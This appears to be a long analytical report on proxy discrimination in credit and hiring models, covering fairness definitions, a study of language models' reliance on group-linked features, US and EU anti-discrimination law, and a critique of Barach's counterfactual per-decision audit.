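The lender would then approve 87.5% of men with steady jobs and 100% of women with steady jobs. Some such difference is unavoidable. If the lender approved a share p of people with steady jobs and a share s of everyone else, regardless of sex, it would approve 0.6p + 0.4s of women and 0.8p + 0.2s of men. These are equal only if p = s, in which case employment has no effect on the decision. He, Li and colleagues state more generally that when qualifications and group membership are associated, no score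 from fully independent features can be both informative about qualifications and unrelated to the group among equally qualified people.

One argument for accepting this result is that the recorded qualifications may be wrong. Zhao and Gordon's formula counts disagreements with the labels as errors, so if the labels are biased, some of these errors are corrections. If the lender's records had missed 20 women with steady jobs, for example, equal approval rates would match the groups' true qualification rates. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) considers demographic parity justified in areas such as hiring, loans and education, where past data are likely to reflect prejudice and there is no agreed ground truth. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that parity can sometimes be justified as affirmative action even when the groups' true rates differ.

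*A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) objects that in hiring, parity can be unfair to individuals who differ in skills the job requires. It treats equal rates as a long-term goal that employers should not strictly enforce while qualifications differ substantially. It also warns that parity can make a group look worse. In the lending example, everyone approved without a steady job is a woman, so if those borrowers default more often, the lender's records will make women look like riskier borrowers. Equal rates also do not determine who is chosen within each group. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) notes that a lender could achieve them with an arbitrary rule for one group. Parity can even hurt members of the group it is meant to protect, such as the stronger women in the admissions example.

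Full independence is therefore easiest to justify when the difference between groups comes from faulty records, and hardest to justify when the difference is real and a wrong approval does harm, as when a lender gives someone a loan they can't repay.

He, Li and colleagues propose the narrower goal of equalizing the groups' average features only among people with the same outcome. In the X-ray study, the linear model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.865 with this method, compared with 0.731 with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a chest tube was about as hard to detect with either method. On the celebrity photographs, the benefit appeared only for strongly associated attributes. The lender could apply this method separately to people with and without steady jobs. This would remove linear excess leakage and keep the proxy correlation, but would also preserve any bias in the records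 of who has a steady job.

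## When does a feature that carries a protected attribute count as an impermissible proxy?

Banning every feature that carries a protected attribute would go too far, because nearly everything that predicts repayment differs somewhat between groups, and a lender that dropped all of it would have little left to base a score on. Developers therefore usually keep some of these features and have to decide which ones are acceptable. Definitions of an impermissible proxy require something more than carrying the attribute, but they differ on what that should be.

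### Association and influence

One answer is that the score must also use the information. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a series of calculations and examine each intermediate result, or component. A model makes proxy use of a protected attribute Z if it has a component X that meets two conditions. The first is association:

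d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z) ≥ ε

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure is 0 if the component and the attribute are independent, and 1 if each determines the other. To test the second condition, influence, an auditor picks a person at random, replaces the component's value with another random person's, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the decision changes. The share of swaps that change the decision must be at least δ.

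Suppose a bank receives 50 applications from each of four ZIP codes. Everyone in W1 and W2 is White, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black.

| Component | What the bank does | Association | Influence | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ZIP code is W1 or W2" | Records it but approves everyone | 1 | 0 | No |
| "ZIP code is W1 or B1" | Approves only these applicants | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| "ZIP code is W1 or W2" | Approves only these applicants | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

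Datta and colleagues look inside the model because a bank can hide proxy use from anyone who sees only its decisions. Suppose half the applicants in every ZIP code are keen to borrow. The bank approves the keen applicants in W1 and W2, but in B1 and B2 it approves only the others, who will probably turn the loan down. It approves 50% of each group, yet "ZIP code is W1 or W2" still has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision. Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One of these is that replacing race with a perfect stand-in should not change the verdict.

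The definition works less well for the "steady employment" output from the first section, whose decimals reveal every applicant's sex. One lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5 on it, while another approves only those who score above 0.9, all of whom are men.

| Component | Association with sex | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output, cutoff at 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| "Output is above 0.5" | 0.02 | 0.42 |
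| Raw output, cutoff at 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| "Output is above 0.9" | 0.45 | 0.48 |

With δ at 0.4, both lenders fail the test at any ε up to 0.54 because of the raw output, and both pass at any higher ε. The raw output carries information about sex and affects the decision, but at the lower cutoff the part that affects the decision is not the part that reveals sex. The list of flagged components is more informative than the pass-or-fail result, since with ε at 0.3 the comparison with the cutoff appears only on the second lender's list.

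A person then has to judge whether each flagged use is acceptable, and Datta and colleagues deliberately leave this judgment out of the mathematics. They note that US law does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when these attributes correlate strongly with race, and that business necessity can excuse other proxies. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), suggests that a lender barred from using health information might still use income and expenses, which are directly relevant to credit. Because the method checks expressions one at a time, it can miss many weak proxies that matter only together.

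Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a proxy, as Sonna and Grastien (2025) note in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They call a feature a proxy if, in some context, its value makes the protected attribute certain. In the German credit records they use, every unmarried person who borrows for a car is a man, so an explanation that cites "single" and "car" can apply only to men, although it never mentions gender. They prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person even though only one uses the protected attribute explicitly. Their definition is brittle because one unmarried woman who borrows for a car would break the rule.

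### Does the feature predict anything within each group?

Some lenders ask what a feature predicts instead of how the model uses it. Upstart, the online lender where Sharma works, checks whether a feature still predicts repayment among people of the same group. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* uses first names as an example. James and Mary were common baby names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s. A model might learn that people named James default more often than people named Michael, but only because the Jameses are older on average. Among people of the same age, the name would not help predict default.

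Suppose there are two groups of 500 borrowers. In the first, 10% default and 20% have a certain trait. In the second, 20% default and 80% have the trait.

| | Have the trait | Of these, default | Lack the trait | Of these, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Group 2 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 60 (12%) |

A lender that cannot see the groups finds that people with the trait default 50% more often than people without it, even though the trait makes no difference within each group. If the lender charges everyone with the trait for an 18% risk, the 100 people in group 1 who have it pay too much, because their actual risk is 10%. They are charged more because they share a trait that is more common in group 2.

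Few real features are this clear-cut. Suppose having the trait raised the default rate by 2 percentage points in each group, to 12% and 22%. The gap in the whole population would then be 8 points (20% against 12%), of which 2 reflect the trait and 6 group membership. Upstart expresses the loss of predictive power as a score and compares it with a threshold, so this feature could pass or fail depending on the threshold. If it passes, a model without data on group membership will still attribute the full 8-point gap to the trait.

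Errors in the group labels make proxies look more legitimate than they are, and Upstart has to estimate its labels from surname and location. If the estimates assign a random tenth of each group to the other, the trait in the table seems to predict default within the first estimated group, with default rates of 13.1% against 10.3%, because that group includes people from both real groups.

The within-group test requires an outcome, which the lender chooses, whereas the distributional proxy test measures only how strongly a feature's values indicate a group. Suppose that in both groups, people with the trait are more likely to repay early, which costs the lender interest. The trait then passes the test if the lender chooses early repayment as the outcome, even though it fails when the outcome is default.

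Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better in other ways. Commuting distance would probably predict lateness within every group, so it would pass a test based on within-group prediction. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes a widely used health-care algorithm that used past spending to measure need and gave Black patients lower risk scores as a result. A feature can pass the same test by predicting spending within each group, even if it doesn't reliably identify who is sick.

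Default is a better outcome to predict than most, because it is close to what costs a lender money and does not depend on a manager's opinion. But earlier decisions affect it. As Swisher points out, a borrower a model classifies as risky pays more interest, which makes financial trouble more likely.

### How much reliance does the evidence support?

A feature can predict the outcome and still receive too much weight. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measure this by comparing a model's reliance on proxies with the reliance that the data support. They gave pairs of simulated patients to four language models and asked which patient in each pair should have priority. Each patient had 6 to 18 numeric fields. Two thirds of the fields always contributed to the patient's true risk. The rest, the proxies, differed on average between two groups that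 the prompts never mentioned, and the researchers controlled whether the proxies also contributed to risk.

For one patient in each pair, Wu and Xiao generated the proxy values that the patient would have as a member of each group and left everything else unchanged. The model's reliance is the resulting difference, in percentage points, in how often it chooses that patient. They repeated the test on a reference model, a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the 80 example patients in the language model's prompt.

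When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero, while the language models' reliance was about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. The language models' reliance hardly changed. For every point the regression's reliance rose, the reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of 0.05 points.

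DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported none and 21 when it supported 23. An auditor who measured only the change in decisions would see almost the same result in both cases, although the first is over-reliance and the second is about right. In a version without example patients, Sonnet under-relied on predictive proxies by 10 to 12 points, compared with the true rule, when the fields had names related to neighborhood and occupation. When the same values had biomarker names, its reliance was close to the rule's in two of three settings. Some of the under-reliance may reflect the meaning of the neighborhood and occupation names, since a high "community health index" suggests a healthier patient.

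How a prompt displays a feature also matters. Wu and Xiao sorted each useless proxy into four categories and labeled the categories either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

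Both versions contain the same information, but all four models relied more on the ordered levels, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Income bands and credit tiers are also ordered, and they often differ between groups. The labels that make these features easy for people to read may therefore also lead a language model to overweight them. Accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because in one setting reliance differed by 16.7 points between models whose accuracy differed by only about two points.

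These patients are simulated, and a test on real hospital records gave mixed results. Replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points. But when the researchers made Medicaid coverage predictive and switched patients to it from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, Sonnet's choices changed by 40.3 points, while the rule supported a change of 10.4 points.

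The two tests can conflict, and statistical support for using a feature does not make that use permissible. A regression that omits group, fitted to the 1,000 borrowers in the earlier table, would show a 6-point difference in default between people with and without the trait. By Wu and Xiao's standard, the evidence supports relying on the trait to that extent, but the trait fails the within-group test because it is a pure proxy. The conflict does not arise among Wu and Xiao's patients because the hidden group had no effect of its own on risk. A reference fitted to biased labels would also support relying on whatever reproduces the bias. Wu and Xiao leave open whether any particular use is fair or lawful.

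### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law approaches the question through two doctrines. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes choosing a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact requires no intent. It covers a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and that the decision maker cannot adequately justify. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer had required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the jobs.

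The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics. For decades, the federal regulation that implements it recognized the second doctrine, disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the doctrine from the regulation. The agency argues that the act, unlike the laws on employment and housing, has no language about the effects of a practice. It also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race and sex when they design their policies.

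Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report from the act's legislative history that named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB writes that no court has specifically ruled on whether the act allows disparate-impact claims, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) states that courts have consistently found that it does.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that two advocacy groups and two firms sued in May to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. Disparate impact still applies to mortgages and other housing decisions under the Fair Housing Act, and to lenders under many states' laws.

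For other loans, the change matters most for leaks that nobody intended. If the lender with the 0.9 cutoff rejects a woman with a steady job, she would struggle to prove intent, and under the new rule she cannot use the doctrine that does not require it. The outcome is less clear if the lender discovers the leak and keeps the model. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court requires that a decision maker acted because of a harmful effect and not merely in spite of it. A court that applied this standard to lending might excuse a lender that knew about the leak.

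Disparate impact remains part of hiring law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate statute covers age. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to avoid using the doctrine as far as possible, but an order cannot repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue.

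Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, sued after employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him more than one hundred times. A court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, and the disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote. A 2025 lawsuit against Sirius XM concerns proxies directly, alleging that a screening tool used schools, employment history and ZIP codes in ways that excluded African-American applicants.

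Swisher argues that plaintiffs often cannot identify which of a hundred features caused a disparity, and proposes that the law presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a system's classifications and a protected attribute exceeds a set threshold. This test would distinguish the two lenders well, since the first lender's approvals, with a cutoff of 0.5, carry 0.035 bits of information about sex, while the second's, with a cutoff of 0.9, carry 0.61 bits. But the first lender approves women at only 75% of the rate for men, which is below the four-fifths guideline used in hiring. A threshold that allowed 0.035 bits would therefore allow gaps that existing guidelines treat as evidence of discrimination.

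European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and neither requires intent. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, using a neutral criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Using some proxies counts as direct discrimination. In 1990, the EU's highest court ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. EU directives forbid discrimination by race and sex in employment and in access to services such as credit, but they cover age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment.

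The EU's AI Act also classifies systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

### What lenders do in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule and did not include smaller institutions. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for fair lending.

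The teams usually start by asking whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Many institutions sort features into red (forbidden), yellow (needs further analysis) and green (clearly defensible). This process catches a feature like first name. But the leaky "steady employment" score could easily be rated green, because its name is defensible and its correlation with sex is weak.

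Models that carry the most legal risk, such as those that approve loans or set prices, also undergo a disparate-impact test, usually with race estimated from surname and address. Methods and thresholds vary widely. One institution compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the risk low if the model does not widen the gap. Another often skips the test when a model uses ordinary credit data, because it considers such models common practice. One engineer said testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

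If a test finds a disparity, many institutions search for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most participants described removing one feature at a time and retraining. This works poorly when features substitute for one another, and several participants called it outdated. A few institutions instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. One participant had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, and another complained that the same firms let a model's performance fall by several percent before retraining it.

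Many institutions also keep model builders away from data on race and sex, because they fear that using it would itself be disparate treatment. In some, the builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who learned only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Another institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, so that they cannot work out the demographic data by trial and error.

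The business side makes the final decision and can reject a fairer model as too expensive. The institution then writes a justification for regulators that lists the model's features, the test results and any alternatives it rejected. Black and colleagues found that some teams put more effort into this document than into finding a better model.

Participants said the work happened more because of regulators' examinations than because of lawsuits. Those examinations have already changed. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), from the law firm Venable, notes that the agency had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision before the new rule took effect and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Mondaq's legal commentary *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment and proxies but to keep doing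 disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable for disparate impact under housing law and many state laws.

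## What does a counterfactual audit of a score measure?

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor changes a person's protected attribute, or signals of it, and measures how the score changes. The audit addresses whether a particular applicant would have been approved as a member of another group. Lenders' disparate-impact tests cannot show this because they compare groups. The result of the audit depends on what else the auditor changes along with the attribute.

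### Three kinds of audit

Suppose an employer's scoring system adds up three things: 2 points for each hour per week an applicant worked in their last job, 4 points if the application form says "male", and a "leadership" rating that a language model computes from the cover letter. The model rates an otherwise identical letter 3 points higher when it describes a man. Anna worked 38 hours a week, and three auditors ask how she would have scored as a man.

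| Audit | What changes | What the auditor needs | Question it answers | Change in Anna's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the application | Name, pronouns and the entry on the form | The original documents and access to the whole system | Does the system respond to signals of sex? | +7 |
| Resetting named features | Only the feature "male" | The feature values, access to the final scoring step and a list of features to reset | Do the listed features change the score? | +4 |
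| Computing a causal counterfactual | Sex and everything it affects | Data and a model of what causes what | How would she have scored if she had been a man all along? | +17 |

Correspondence experiments edit the application. The admissions study, for example, compared male and female versions of each file. In this kind of audit, the language model rates the edited letter, so the result includes the 3 extra points for leadership. Resetting a feature leaves those points out because the language model has already rated the letter. The third auditor also assumes that Anna would have worked five more hours a week as a man, which adds 10 points. All three calculations are correct, so "the effect of gender on the score" is ambiguous unless the auditor names the procedure.

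### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define the causal version. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with protected attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. U stands for background factors that the attribute does not affect, and the arrow means setting the attribute to a value and letting the consequences follow. In words, the person's predictions must have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where the person belonged to another group.

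The calculation has three steps. In Anna's case, the auditor assumes that men work 40 + U hours a week and women work 35 + U, where U is the combined effect of everything else that influences hours.

1. Abduction infers the background factors from what the auditor observes. Anna worked 38 hours, so her U is 3.
2. Action changes the attribute from woman to man.
3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream. As a man, Anna would have worked 43 hours.

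A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. This can require using the attribute itself. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously. An insurer that ignores race and prices by car color alone overcharges people of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both car color and race separates the effect of aggressiveness from the effect of race, so the insurer can charge only for aggressiveness.

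Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affect college grades, admission test scores and law school grades, and that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", affects all three but is independent of race and sex. A predictor that used only estimated knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. They then treated their causal model as true and changed each student's race, which shifted the predictions of both comparison models. Changing sex had almost no effect, because sex barely affected grades or test scores in the fitted causal model.

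The drawback of this method is that it requires a causal model. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later account of the same definition, lists one as a requirement alongside the training data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data cannot fully test such a model. Suppose U is distributed symmetrically around zero, and a second auditor assumes that women work 35 − U hours instead of 35 + U. Both assumptions predict the same distribution of hours for men and for women. But Anna's U is now −3, so as a man she would have worked 37 hours, and her score would rise by 5 points instead of 17. Nobody can observe Anna as both a woman and a man, so no record of applicants can show which auditor is right.

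The definition also treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, including effects on hours worked, which an employer might consider a legitimate criterion. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some causal paths and forbid others. Someone then has to decide which paths to allow, and an auditor makes a simpler version of the same decision when choosing which features to reset.

### Resetting features one decision at a time

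*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) builds an audit on resets. Barach, an independent researcher, argues that figures for whole groups are of little use to a rejected candidate or to a reviewer choosing which cases to reopen. The method needs no causal model, only the ability to submit feature values to the scoring system and read the score.

The auditor first sorts the features into "merit" features, which a fair system may use, and "protected" ones, which cover the protected attributes and their close proxies. The audit then scores each person twice, once as they are (x) and once with the protected features set to the values of the advantaged group (x′):

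Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

A negative Δ means the protected features lowered the person's score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff τ, the decision flips. Barach counts a person as harmed if the system rejected them but would have advanced them after the reset.

Barach tested the audit on two public datasets, training a logistic regression on each to stand in for hiring software. In the Adult census data, an income above $50,000 represents advancing to the next stage. Sex, race and being 40 or older are protected, while education, weekly hours and type of employer count as merit. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, a low-risk classification is the favorable outcome. Only race is protected there, and age counts as merit even though it is protected in Adult. The models received the protected features as inputs, so they could use race and sex directly.

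| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Favorable decisions | 12.8% | 60.5% |
| Decisions that flip | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Rejections that become favorable | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Disparate impact ratio before correction | 0.078 (sex), 0.386 (race) | 0.645 (race) |
| Disparate impact ratio after correction | 0.449 (sex), 0.582 (race) | 0.703 (race) |

"Correction" here means replacing each flipped decision with the decision after the reset. It raises all three ratios, but none reaches 0.80.

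### Who gains from the correction

A ratio can rise because the disadvantaged group does better or because the advantaged group does worse. Readers can estimate which happened from Barach's figures, which include the overall rate of favorable decisions, the flips in each direction and each group's share of the records.

| Group | Favorable decisions before | Favorable decisions after |
|---|---|---|
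| Adult, men | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Adult, women | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Adult, white | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| Adult, non-white | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| COMPAS, white | 77% | 77% |
| COMPAS, Black | 50% | 54% |

On COMPAS, the correction helps Black defendants and leaves white defendants unaffected. On Adult, about half as many people advance after the correction. The ratio for race improves from 0.386 to 0.582 even though fewer non-white people advance, because the rate for white people falls further. An employer could then lower the cutoff to fill the places, but couldn't tell from the ratio alone that this was needed.

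The losses on Adult do not fit the baseline that Barach describes. If the reset gives everyone the values of the advantaged groups, and the model scores those groups higher, the reset cannot lower a score, so Δ should never be positive. The COMPAS averages are consistent with this, at 0.00 points for white defendants and −1.21 for Black defendants. On Adult, the average Δ is −7.95 for women but +7.49 for men and +3.55 for white people, which means the reset lowered the average scores of men and of white people.

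The most likely explanation is age. Barach codes people aged 40 or older as disadvantaged because US law protects them from age discrimination. But the model predicts income, which tends to rise with age until late in a career, so it probably gives older people higher scores. Setting everyone to "under 40" would then lower older men's scores and turn many of their advances into rejections. Barach's stated rule treats the group with the higher rate of favorable outcomes as the advantaged one, so it would have required the opposite setting.

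The Adult analysis may instead have reset the protected features to their averages, which would also produce positive shifts for advantaged groups and negative ones for disadvantaged groups. Barach rejects such a baseline because people would show a shift merely for differing from the average, and the 0.00 on COMPAS suggests that the code did not use it there. Reporting Δ separately for sex, race and age would show which explanation is right.

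The reset changed 8.0% of all decisions, turning 0.90% from rejections into advances and 7.1% from advances into rejections. Under either explanation, the 8.0% is therefore not the share of people whom the model rejected because of their sex, race or age.

### The gap that remains

Barach attributes the remaining disparity to merit features, such as education and hours worked, that are correlated with sex and race. Part of this explanation follows from the design. After the reset, everyone has the same protected values, so the model's output can differ between people only because of their merit features. Any remaining difference between men's and women's rates must come through those features. Barach calls this "proxy leakage", but it is proxy correlation, because education and hours are recorded facts rather than values that a model computed.

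The study does not show which merit features are responsible, or how strongly each is associated with sex or race. A reconstruction test on the merit features alone would establish that they encode these attributes. To measure how much each feature contributes to the gap, an auditor could give some women more weight in the calculation and others less, until women's weekly hours had the same distribution as men's, and then recompute the corrected ratio. If it rose from 0.449 to 0.70, for example, hours would account for much of the disparity. The auditor could do the same for education and type of employer. Matching all the merit features jointly would bring the ratio to 1, because the corrected decisions depend only on those features.

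Neither test would show whether the model weights hours and education correctly. Barach's models receive race and sex directly, so they gain little from using hours as a proxy for sex. Retraining them without the protected features and comparing the weights would show how much the merit features then act as proxies for sex.

Barach also presents the average shifts as "faithful", meaning they reproduce the disparity between groups. The numbers support this claim for only one of the datasets.

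| Comparison | Difference in average Δ | Difference in favorable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 15.44 points | 17.0 percentage points |
| Adult, race | 7.87 points | 8.7 percentage points |
| COMPAS, race | 1.21 points | 27.2 percentage points |

The largest disparity goes with the smallest shift because, by Barach's own derivation, the difference in average Δ equals only the part of the score gap that comes from the protected features, not the part that comes from merit features. On COMPAS, the merit features, which include age and the number of prior offenses, evidently account for most of the gap. An auditor who looked only at Δ would conclude that race hardly mattered to the system, even though it favored white defendants by 27 points.

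### The four-fifths rule as a benchmark

The 0.80 figure is the four-fifths guideline used in hiring, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a difference too small to breach the four-fifths guideline can still count as evidence of disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer whose procedure fails can defend it by showing that it validly predicts job performance. The Uniform Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age.

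A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself make a decision unlawful. Barach's datasets contain no hiring decisions, so the benchmark is only a familiar point of comparison.

The ratio depends heavily on what share of people the system selects. After correction, about 8.1% of men and 3.6% of women advance on Adult. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply that the average man scores about 0.4 standard deviations above the average woman. If the cutoff were lowered so that half of men passed, about 35% of women would pass and the ratio would be 0.69. If 80% of men passed, the ratio would be 0.84 and the system would satisfy the rule, even though the merit features would carry as much information about sex as before.

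The EEOC may soon rescind its version of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to do so went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule. The agency says the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Independently of the guidelines, Barach notes, a New York City law requires automated hiring tools to undergo annual independent audits that report selection ratios.

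### A detection score measured against itself

Barach's headline result is that the size of Δ identifies flipped decisions on Adult with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group membership. But the same reset defines both Δ and the flips. A decision flips when the scores before and after the reset lie on opposite sides of the cutoff. Anyone who has computed Δ has both scores and can find every flip without error by comparing them with the cutoff. The 0.963 measures how well one can guess the flips from the size of Δ without using the cutoff.

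That guess works well partly because a logistic regression's scores change fastest around 50, which is the usual cutoff and appears to be the one Barach used. A protected feature with a fixed weight therefore changes scores near the cutoff the most. Ranking people by closeness to the cutoff, without any information about protected features, gives an AUC of 0.883. With one protected feature and a cutoff of 50, the ranking is mathematically guaranteed to be perfect, which explains the AUC of 1.000 on COMPAS.

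At a different cutoff, Δ would be a poorer guide to whether a decision flips. A feature that raises one person's score from 38 to 62 would raise another's from about 85 to 94. If the cutoff were 90, only the second person's decision would flip, although the first person's Δ is more than twice as large.

The same problem affects the claim about saving reviewers' time. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of Adult decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the harmed candidates, against 6% when reviewers choose decisions by group membership. Finding 80% of them requires reviewing 34% of decisions. But under Barach's definition of harm, an auditor who listed the rejections that the reset reversed would find all of the harmed candidates in 0.90% of decisions.

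Barach does show that an earlier version of the method was worse. It ranked decisions by the share of the explanation that came from protected features, and its AUC for flips was 0.265, below chance. A large share doesn't flip the decision if the applicant is far from the cutoff. But to show that the audit finds bias, researchers would need a standard that does not come from the reset, such as the labels with a known amount of added bias that the admissions study used.

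### An explanation that does not add up

Barach illustrates the audit with one rejected person from the Adult data, whose score rises from 28.1 to 66.3 after the reset. The accompanying explanation lists how much each protected feature contributed.

| Protected feature | Contribution in points |
|---|---|
| Female | −9.83 |
| Age over 40 | −7.16 |
| Minority race | −4.52 |
| Sum | −21.51 |
| Measured shift Δ | −38.1 |

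The listed contributions leave almost 17 points unexplained, partly because Barach computes Δ by querying the real scoring system but takes the contributions from a linear approximation of it. The approximation has to give a set of features the same value for everybody. In the real system, a logistic regression, the same features can be worth 38 points to someone in the middle of the scale and about 4 points to someone who starts at 1.

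The contributions may also be measured from the wrong baseline. The audit multiplies each feature's weight by its value, and Barach had standardized the features so that zero is the average. If the approximation used those standardized values, −9.83 is the difference between this woman and the average for the data, in which a third of the people are women. The difference between her and a man would be about −14.7.

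The age entry adds to the doubts about the baseline. If being over 40 lowers scores, as the list suggests, then all three disadvantaged groups lose points, and a reset to the advantaged values could not have lowered men's scores by an average of 7.49. If being over 40 raises scores, the −7.16 could belong to a person under 40 who doesn't get the increase, and the label would suggest the opposite.

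Barach recommends such explanations as a way for candidates to contest a rejection. In this case, adding the listed 21.5 points back to 28.1 gives 49.6. With a cutoff of 50, a candidate who relied on the list would conclude that the application would have been rejected anyway, but the re-scored application passes by 16 points.

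## What do counterfactual audits miss?

A counterfactual audit measures only the effect of the changes the auditor made, on the applications and in the setting the auditor chose. Even without calculation errors, it can miss most of what puts a group at a disadvantage, because it doesn't measure the effects of other signals, or effects on other applicants or in other settings.

### Signals the audit leaves alone

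Suppose an employer's scoring system gives every applicant 40 points and adds 30 for having no gaps in employment. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 80 men and 50 women have no gaps.

The system also receives each applicant's sex but gives it no weight, so changing "female" to "male" changes nobody's score. Yet the average score is 64 for men and 55 for women, entirely because of differences in their employment records, and the employer interviews 80 men and 50 women.

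The audit would give the same result whether employment gaps predict poor work or the system learned the 30-point difference from managers who held maternity leave against women. The admissions rubric likewise showed almost no bias in the audit when its labels overvalued majors that men chose more often. Barach's resets left large gaps between groups on both datasets.

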